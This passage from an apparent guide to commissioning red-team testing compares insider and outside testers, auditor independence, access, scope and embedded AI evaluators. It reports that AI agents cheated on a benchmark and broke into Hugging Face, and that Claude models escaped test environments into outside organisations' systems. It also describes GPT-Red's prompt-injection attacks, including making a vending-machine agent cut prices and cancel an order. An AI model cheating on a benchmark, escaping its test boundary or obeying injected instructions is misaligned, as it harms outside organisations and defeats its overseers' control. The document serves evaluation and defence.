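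Ahmad and colleagues prefer internal testers for some jobs. Internal testers can make early observations that help in designing the outside test, and they can examine material that outsiders can't see because of legal or intellectual-property concerns. Outside testing is also expensive, and outside testers with their own research or business interests get an early look at the product, which may give them an advantage over their competitors.

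Outside testers may also disagree with the company about whether a behaviour is acceptable, which can be useful. The shop's engineers know that the agent is allowed to offer a £10 voucher to any customer who complains twice, so they would not report it. An outside tester might report that the agent rewards people for complaining. The shop may still decide to keep the vouchers, but it will do so knowing about this drawback.

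### Claude as an outside reviewer of Firefox

In early 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unknown flaws in Firefox, which insiders and outsiders had already searched for two decades (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

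Anthropic had an interest in an impressive result, since it sells Claude. But Mozilla's engineers confirmed the flaws themselves and shipped the fixes, so the count doesn't rest on Anthropic's word. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that many of the less serious findings were of a kind Mozilla traditionally caught by fuzzing, but that Claude also found classes of logic error that fuzzing had not uncovered.

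Anthropic's researchers, the outside testers, relied on Mozilla to judge which flaws mattered. They checked the first flaws by hand before reporting them, which took so long that the model had found fifty more ways to crash the browser by the time they filed the first report. Someone from Mozilla then told them to send everything in bulk and helped them learn which cases its engineers cared about. The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, of which 90 were ordinary bugs.

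Mozilla soon moved the search in-house. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a harness its engineers built, software that lets a model run tests on code and check whether suspected flaws are real. They gave each run a specific file to search, and added steps to remove duplicates, rank the findings and track repairs. Mozilla's AI code reviews in earlier years had raised too many false alarms. A harness that has to reproduce a flaw before reporting it avoids much of that problem.

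The engineers started with Opus 4.6 and later switched to a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025.

| Who found the flaws fixed in April 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| Mozilla by other means or in other releases | 111 | 26% |
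| External reporters | 41 | 10% |

Mozilla's AI harness also found two-thirds of the flaws in the middle row, and fuzzing and other older techniques found the remaining flaws, about 37. Outsiders supplied only a tenth of the total, but their 41 reports exceed the number of flaws Mozilla fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla says outside reports had risen significantly. Their share fell because the insiders' output grew much faster.

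The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug among them that "an elite human researcher" could not have found. Yet such researchers had evidently missed these bugs, including one that had been in the code for 20 years. The simplest explanation is that nobody had enough expert time to read all the code that closely. An organisation short of expert time can now buy computing time to do some of that work.

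Such a model is hard to class as an inside or outside tester. Claude had no part in building Firefox, so it wasn't reviewing its own design. But in April, Mozilla's staff ran it, chose many of the files it searched and decided what to do with the results. A company may be able to get a reviewer that is new to its code by running a model in-house, but not one that is free to publish an unwelcome result.

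In Mozilla's account, outside researchers and its own engineers both helped strengthen the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The outside researchers had reported several ways to escape it in recent years. Mozilla's engineers knew the code well enough to change the design that made these escapes possible, instead of fixing them one at a time. When they later read the logs of the AI search, they saw that the model had tried to escape this way many times and failed.

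### GPT-Red, OpenAI's in-house attacker

The case for inside testing is strongest where a developer can train its own attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, a model it announced in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the company did this because existing red-teaming methods could not be scaled up and its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests.

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's or developer's wishes. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how GPT-Red trained by attacking a set of defender models over many rounds. It earned a reward when it caused a valid failure. The defenders earned one when they resisted and still completed their original task, so they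 could not win by refusing to do anything. Each side improved against the other. OpenAI used as much computing power as for some of its largest training jobs of this kind, which few outside testers could afford.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers on a replica of an existing test. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios were not in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios. The human testers succeeded in 13 percent, according to *Штучний хакер від OpenAI*, a Ukrainian news report from 24tv.ua.

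The gap is large, but its meaning depends on how many tries each side had. If one success is enough to count a scenario as broken, a tester who succeeds on 13 percent of independent tries would break about 84 percent of scenarios with thirteen tries at each (1 − 0.87¹³). GPT-Red could therefore, in principle, have reached its score through persistence while being no better than the people on any single try. Its makers claim persistence as one of its strengths. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dylan Hunn says it is very good at working out which version of an attack is most effective. Real attackers can be persistent too, so the result is still useful to a defender. But the test compared a machine with people, not insiders with outsiders.

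A second test was more like the furniture shop's situation. It targeted an AI agent that another company, Andon Labs, built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red made the live agent cut one item's price to 50 cents, list an expensive item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and Help Net Security says new safeguards are being tested. OpenAI uses GPT-Red mainly on its own models, but in this test it was an outside tester.

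GPT-Red also found an attack that exploits a model's trust in its own reasoning notes. OpenAI's researchers said they had not seen it before. It resembles Tsui's finding that models often leave errors uncorrected when the errors appear to be their own. Early on, the attack fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time, according to Help Net Security, and after OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to training, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10 percent. An outside team could have reported the same weakness but could not have put thousands of variations straight into the next model's training.

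GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train it, so that rate is a poor guide to how it would do against an unfamiliar attacker. Its result on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark is more informative. It failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, though OpenAI ran that test too.

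The method also has a limit that more computing power won't remove. OpenAI's staff designed the scenarios in which GPT-Red trained, and it was rewarded for reaching goals within them. Its training would not have rewarded it for reporting that a voice assistant was imitating its users unless somebody had already thought of that as a failure. It therefore has the same problem with the specification as the builder, though it can search within the specification faster than any person. OpenAI's 2024 account of its methods described a similar division of labour, with people contributing varied ideas and automation producing examples in bulk. According to 24tv.ua, the company still regards human testing as necessary.

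### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Insiders usually test first, which distorts any count of who found more. Suppose the shop's agent has 100 flaws. Its engineers have a 60 percent chance of finding each flaw and an outside team has a 50 percent chance, independently of each other. If the engineers go first, they find 60 and fix them, and the outsiders find half of the remaining 40, or 20. The engineers appear three times as good. If the outsiders go first, they find 50, and the engineers find 60 percent of the remaining 50, or 30. The outsiders now appear better, even though only the order changed.

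Real flaws also vary in difficulty, and the team that tests first finds the easy ones. Outside testers who go second may therefore report few flaws even if they did good work. A fair comparison would give both teams the same version of the system at the same time and keep each from seeing the other's results.

Other differences favour the outsiders. According to Atefi and colleagues, at least 1,297 external people reported flaws in Chromium's stable releases, so a commissioner who hires four people should not expect similar results. Companies also write articles about outsiders who find many vulnerabilities, such as the one who found 22, but seldom about consultants who find none.

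Differences in access may be the main obstacle to applying the browser evidence elsewhere. Chromium and Firefox are open-source, so a bounty hunter can read the same code as an employee, but the shop's testers will have only a customer login. An outsider's record on Firefox therefore may not predict what she would find in a closed product.

No study described here holds testing order, number of testers, hours, skill and access all equal. Atefi and colleagues have by far the most data, but they count reports rather than the effort behind them. A company with two products could run a better trial. Suppose Team A built a refund agent and Team B built a delivery planner. Each team would test both products for the same number of days, and the company would count the distinct flaws each team found.

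| | Flaws found in refund agent | Flaws found in delivery planner |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 12 (own product) | 10 |
| Team B | 15 | 6 (own product) |

The teams found 18 flaws in their own products and 25 in each other's. Each total includes every team and every product once, so the gap is not simply due to one team being more skilled or one product having more flaws. One such trial would prove little, but a dozen would give a useful measure of the effect of familiarity with a product. They would not show whether working for a different company has a further effect, since all the testers have the same employer.

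A commissioner needs to know what outsiders would add to the flaws that staff already know about, not which group is better in general. The shop can collect evidence on this with little effort. Before the outside test begins, its engineers list every flaw they know of and date the list. Afterwards, the shop counts how many outside findings are missing from it. If nearly all the findings were already listed, the next year's money is probably better spent on repairs.

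Until the shop has its own figures, the evidence favours dividing the work by task.

| Task | Who suits it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking known shortcuts and switched-off safeguards | Insiders | They know where these are |
| Testing early versions and every later change | Insiders, with automated tools | The work recurs too often to hire for each time |
| Trying many variations of a known attack | Insiders, with an AI attacker if they can get one | The results can go straight into repairs or training |
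| Examining material that the company can't legally share | Insiders | Outsiders can't see it |
| Looking for kinds of harm that nobody has listed | Outsiders | They have different experience and don't share the builders' picture of the user |
| Judging answers in medicine, law, biology or another language | Outsiders, unless staff have the expertise | A tester must be able to recognise a dangerous answer |
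| Giving customers or regulators a reason to trust the result | Outsiders who are also independent | Staff have a stake in the result |
| Setting priorities for a test | Both | Insiders know the system, and outsiders can widen the list |
| Searching a large body of code with an AI model | Both | Either side can run the model, but insiders can best say which findings matter |
| Checking a repair | Both | Insiders can repeat the original test, and outsiders can look for a way round the repair |

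## Setting independence, access and scope

The contract limits what even the best outside tester can find and report. Whoever commissions the test normally settles how testers are paid and selected first, then their access and legal permission, then the scope and rules of the test, and finally who may publish the result.

### Who pays and who chooses

The clearest evidence on pay and selection comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each plant hires and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested whether different terms for auditors would make these reports more honest.

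The old system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

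The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technicians from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

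Auditors on the old terms tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Terms | Auditors' readings | Back-check readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particle limit, but back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Plants audited under the new terms also later polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

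Some firms audited plants under both sets of terms at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new terms. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. For instance, if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks.

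They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and red-teaming differs from pollution auditing in important ways. A technician can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but nobody can measure the true number of flaws in the furniture shop's refund agent. If a second team retests part of the system and finds something new, the first team may have been unlucky rather than lenient. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable testers. Gujarat had more willing auditors than it needed, but few teams can test the most advanced AI models.

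The motives also differ. The Gujarat plants wanted a clean report to show the regulator, while a shop that tests its agent for its own benefit wants to find the flaws and so has less reason to reward a lenient tester. If the shop plans to show the report to an insurer or a large customer, it has more reason to favour leniency. It can then copy the cheaper parts of the experiment by letting someone outside the product team choose the testers, fixing the fee in advance, and telling the testers that a second team will retest a fifth of their work. The £500 reward for each reproducible flaw already pays testers to report problems, though it may tempt them to split one flaw into three.

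Some evaluators of AI models take no payment for their work. METR's *Featured Research* page states that the nonprofit takes no compensation for evaluating advanced AI models, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment for an assessment at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI will cover the computing costs and must approve each member of Transluce's team.

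Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. Evaluators who refuse payment avoid one conflict of interest, but they still depend on the developer for access and may not be invited back if they publish a harsh report.

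### What each kind of access allows

The access testers get determines which questions they can answer.

| Access | A question it can help answer | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's login | Can a stranger talk the agent into a false refund? | Why the attack worked |
| The model without safeguards, plus its written reasoning | What could the model do if the safeguards failed? | How the company trained the model and uses it internally |
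| Documents and interviews | Do the company's records support its claims? | Anything the company left out of the records |
| Training data, logs and saved versions of the model | When did a behaviour begin, and did training reward it? | Anything outside the agreed selection |
| Access like an employee's | What do staff know that no report mentions? | Whatever the company still withholds |

These kinds of access can be combined. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem. From the chain of thought, evaluators can see, for example, that a model considered cheating before answering honestly, which they could not tell from the answer alone.

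For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such access lets a reviewer check a company's reasoning as well as its product. But a reviewer who sees only the documents the company picked can't tell whether other documents contradict them.

Access helps outside investigators little if they don't have enough time to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the break-in initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Extra days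 on site might have improved the investigation more than extra documents.

The cheapest way for the furniture shop to improve the testers' access is probably to give them an hour with the engineer who built the refund tool and knows its shortcuts. The testers should try some attacks first, so that they don't start out with the engineer's picture of the system.

### Permission to test

Someone who tests a company's system without permission may break its terms of use, or the law, by doing the same things a hired tester does. The contract protects the shop's four testers, but a customer who notices the forged-receipt trick and tries it once to check that it works has no such protection, and so may prefer not to report it.

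Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments for AI developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts for such testing. Researchers need both because a company can end a study by closing an account, without going to court.

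The hard part is deciding who counts as acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of the legal safe harbour is that the company should not decide this at its "sole discretion", as they found Meta and Anthropic did at the time. If the company does decide, its promise protects researchers least when they have found something embarrassing. Companies also reasonably worry that a criminal caught extracting dangerous instructions from a model could claim to be doing research. An outside arbiter could help with both problems, though it would take longer to decide than a company's own abuse team.

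In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. A trick that works on one model often works on others, so telling only one developer may leave other companies' models exposed.

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have greatly widened access for evaluators they choose. Their 2026 programmes cover named organisations under negotiated agreements, but not uninvited researchers. The furniture shop could cover uninvited testers by publishing a short notice. It would state which tests the shop allows on a customer's own account, where to send a report, and that the shop will not ban or sue anyone who follows the notice.

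### How security practice sets scope

Security testers set scope in several ways, and the choice affects what kind of flaw they are likely to find.

A compliance test starts with a list of assets. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires yearly penetration tests of the systems that handle card data. Employees may do the testing if they are organisationally independent of the people who run those systems. A test scoped this way is easy to price and repeat, so the commissioner can compare results from year to year. It works badly when the list omits a weak system.

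A goal-based test gives the testers a target and lets them choose how to reach it. The shop could ask its team to get a refund for an order that never existed, using any method that doesn't harm a real person. The testers could combine chats with calls to the help desk, so they are more likely than a compliance team to find a weakness between two systems. But, like the covert teams in the guide by Scarfone and colleagues, they may stop at the first method that works.

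The scope of a threat-led test is based on research into real attackers. The Bank of England introduced such a scheme, CBEST, for British financial firms in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. A threat intelligence company studies who would want to attack a particular bank, how such groups work, and what they could learn about the bank. It turns this research into scenarios, which the testers then act out on the bank's live systems. Only a small control group at the bank knows about the exercise. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders review the attack together and plan repairs.

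The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for financial firms that the authorities select. Article 26 generally requires a test at least every three years, though the authorities can change the interval. It also requires banks that the EU classifies as significant to use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff for some tests but must hire external testers for every third one. Under Article 27, a firm that uses its own staff needs the authority's approval, and its threat intelligence must still come from outside the firm.

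If the bank's own staff write the scenarios, even external testers may spend three months attacking the places the bank already worries about. The rule on intelligence addresses this problem, because an outside intelligence company can bring up an attacker the bank has never considered. But the company can describe only attackers that somebody has studied, and criminals have targeted banks for much longer than they have targeted AI agents that issue refunds. The shop could therefore base half of its test on research into refund fraud and leave the other half open.

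### What an exclusion hides

Suppose the shop has ten serious flaws. Six are in the agent and its tools, three appear when the agent passes a customer to a human clerk, and one is in the connection to the payment provider. The shop's brief excludes its human staff and the payment provider, so testers who find every flaw within the scope report six. The shop repairs all six and tells its board that no findings remain open, but it still has four serious flaws, any one of which is enough for a fraudster. The testers' detection rate is 100 percent within the scope and 60 percent for the whole shop.

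The shop has good reasons to limit the scope. It can't authorise an attack on the payment provider, because it doesn't own the provider's systems. Tricking a clerk could get the clerk into trouble, and attacking the live shop could expose customers' addresses. A narrow scope also lets a small team work in more depth. Four people with ten days might learn a lot about refunds, but might learn very little about any one area if they also had to cover deliveries, staff training and the warehouse.

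The same trade-off appears in tests of AI models. METR's new alignment assessment at OpenAI, which looks for unwanted behaviour in a model, covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, which may let it study the run closely. But the assessment would miss a problem that arose only in another run, however well METR did its work.

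Some exclusions are less defensible, such as leaving out a tool because its manager expects it to fail. A commissioner can discourage this by asking for a reason for each exclusion, the name of the person who made it, and a plan for testing the excluded part another way. For example, the payment provider may be able to share its own test results, and the shop can test its help desk with actors and clerks who have agreed to take part. Testers should also be free to report a suspected flaw outside the scope without pursuing it, because the shop may otherwise never hear about it.

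Transluce has agreed a useful rule for changing the scope during a test. Its staff can ask OpenAI for more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

### Rules that the test environment enforces

A human tester told to "use only the dummy accounts" understands the rule and risks her livelihood by breaking it. An AI agent may ignore the rule while pursuing its goal, or leave the test and treat real systems as part of it. Several incidents in 2026 showed the danger of relying on an instruction, or on a boundary that nobody had checked properly.

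OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide. METR's August 2026 report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The set-up failed to isolate the agents from each other or from outside systems.

On 30 July Anthropic reported that, during its own cybersecurity tests, Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had then entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests were misconfigured and that some dated back to April. A faulty test boundary can evidently go undisclosed, and perhaps unnoticed, for months.

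Cybersecurity tests need a particularly reliable boundary because evaluators sometimes reduce or remove the controls that normally stop a model from writing malicious software, as Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains. After the Claude incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused some internal testing. It has since strengthened its test infrastructure, imposed new requirements on outside organisations that run high-risk tests, and resumed the external evaluations. The new requirements matter to any commissioner whose testers bring their own equipment, because the boundary may then be on a machine the commissioner has never inspected.

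The shop can turn most of its rules into properties of the test system.

| Rule in the brief | How the shop can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Use only the twenty dummy accounts | Put no other accounts on the test copy |
| Leave the payment provider alone | Connect the refund tool to a simulator and block every route to the provider |
| Stop if real customer data appears | Suspend the test automatically when a record lacks the dummy marker |
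| Finish after ten working days | Make every login expire on the tenth day |

Before the test starts, someone who did not build the test copy should try to reach the internet and the live shop from inside it. Both attempts should fail. The shop also needs someone who watches the outgoing connections and can stop the test without asking a manager.

Tighter boundaries make a test less realistic. A flaw that depends on a live payment service may not appear with a simulator, and an agent cut off from the internet may behave differently from one in ordinary use. The shop can test those parts separately with human testers and very small refunds. This is slower, but a mistake would cost a few pounds rather than compromise another company's data.

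### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months, with more access than outside testers usually get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies had signed agreements by late November, on quite different terms.

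On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

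OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine the large training run and may also assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire therefore seems closer to a consultant than an independent assessor, though it will also publish findings.

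The agreements with METR at Anthropic, and with Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI, have the clearest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
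| Notable limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks with staff only if OpenAI has approved them or is told first | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Company's power over the report | Narrow redactions but no veto on findings | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information |

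OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also says outsiders need to interview employees because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

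A company has legitimate reasons to control its employees' conversations with outside evaluators, since an engineer might accidentally reveal a trade secret. But an employee who has to speak through an approved channel may leave out something the evaluators need to know. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions as essential to the agreement.

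Even evaluators with wide access may not be able to publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

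This is an improvement on METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Readers now know where evidence is missing, but they still can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions. They have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. When outsiders can't publish their evidence, a second evaluator with the same access would help, because the two could reach their conclusions separately. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is a partial substitute, because Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

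### What the law requires

These programmes are voluntary. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that without uniform rules, evaluators face unequal bargaining power and possible conflicts of interest. A company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can look for another, as a plant in Gujarat could look for another auditor.

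The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55, developers must carry out and document the testing, but they don't have to use outsiders. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far third parties took part in their risk assessments, so a developer can comply by disclosing that none did. Both laws are therefore less strict about who does the testing than DORA is for large banks.

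Where the law requires an outside audit, the scope can be very narrow. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. A tool could pass and still reject every applicant who took a career break, or obey instructions an applicant hid in a CV.

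The EU's Digital Services Act has a much wider requirement, a yearly independent audit of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits the other work an auditor may do for the same company. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment and payment from a central fund.

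## Writing instructions for human reviewers

After signing the contract, the commissioner still has to decide how precisely to tell human testers what to look for. Most of the useful experiments on this question study people who check code or medical scans for errors, because researchers can plant errors in such material and count how many people find them. The furniture shop has to extrapolate from these studies to red-teaming, and it shouldn't assume that AI testers would respond to the same instructions in the same way.

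### Asking developers to look for security flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 150 people reviewed the same 160 lines of code. Most had worked as developers for at least three years. The code registered new users of a website, and the researchers had planted two security flaws in it. Whenever a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

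Each participant received one of four sets of instructions at random. One group got an ordinary request to review the code. A second group also learned that the researchers were interested in security, and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups got all of this plus a checklist, and were asked to work through every item. One group's checklist had 22 questions, taken from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The other group's had seven, all relevant to the code under review.

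| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with tailored 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61 percent, but 28 of 41 is 68 percent.)

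Asking reviewers to look for security flaws greatly increased the share they found, and adding a checklist made no statistically significant difference. Braz and colleagues describe the gain as an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a flaw, but the eightfold increase was in the odds, meaning flaws found divided by flaws missed. Each reviewer had two chances to find a flaw. The 33 reviewers without security instructions found 8 flaws and missed 58, for odds of 0.14. The 41 with security instructions and no checklist found 44 and missed 38, for odds of 1.16. Their detection rate was 54 percent, about 4.4 times the 12 percent rate of the reviewers without security instructions.

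Even 4.4 is an average of two very different results. Detection of MD5 roughly tripled, while detection of the logged password rose about fifteenfold. The fifteenfold figure depends on the one person in the ordinary group who found that flaw, and who said their employer, a bank, sends warning emails about sensitive information in logs. If one more person in that group had found it, the ratio would have halved. A commissioner can conclude that asking helps a great deal with flaws like these, but cannot predict how much it would help with others.

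The reviewers' explanations suggest why the security instructions helped. Reviewers in the ordinary group who missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as how readable the code was. In the group with security instructions but no checklist, those who missed MD5 most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. Instructions can direct reviewers' attention, but they are little help to a reviewer who thinks MD5 is safe.

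Developers may also overestimate how often they think about security unprompted. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners which issues they look for when they review code, and 9 mentioned security. When the survey then raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. Some of those 111 may have given the answer they thought a good developer should give.

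A similar pattern appears when people write code. Braz and colleagues describe studies by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students had to program a way to store passwords. No student stored the passwords securely when the task description didn't mention security. Half of the students were explicitly told to store them securely, and twelve of those achieved some level of security.

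A thorough reviewer would have reported both planted flaws under any of the four briefs, so the security instruction mostly worked by priming reviewers to look for security flaws. It may also have changed what a few reviewers considered in scope. Three reviewers in the ordinary group said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one assumed that a separate security assessment would deal with it. People who commission reviews often leave the scope unstated because it seems obvious to them.

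This result is compatible with Mohanani and colleagues' finding that warning people about their biases rarely helps. "Look for security flaws" gives a reviewer a task, whereas "beware of confirmation bias" leaves the reviewer to work out what to do differently.

Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, and the researchers excluded another 15. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than average. A commissioner who pays reviewers may get similar effort, but someone who adds a security review to a busy team's other work may not.

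### What a narrow instruction may cost

Braz and colleagues removed other defects from the code so that nothing would distract reviewers from the two planted flaws. This made the comparison between instructions cleaner, but it meant they could not measure whether reviewers who concentrated on security missed other defects. The paper also reports no false-alarm rates.

The missing measurement could determine whether a security instruction increases the total number of defects found. Suppose a program has 10 security flaws and 30 other defects. With an ordinary request, reviewers find 12 percent of the security flaws, as in the experiment, and 40 percent of the other defects (an invented figure), for a total of about 13. With a security instruction, they find 54 percent of the security flaws, or about 5, so they need to find about 8 of the other defects, or 26 percent, to match that total.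 If the instruction lowers their detection of other defects from 40 percent to 35 percent, the total rises to about 16 and the instruction is well worth giving. If it lowers detection to 15 percent, the total falls to about 10, though a shop that cares mainly about fraud might still accept that.

### Checklists and assigned defects

The evidence that the checklists failed is weaker than the evidence that the simple instruction worked. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences. For the MD5 flaw, the paper's regression implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 4 for the odds ratio between the tailored checklist and the security instruction alone, so the checklist could have more than halved the odds of finding the flaw or quadrupled them.

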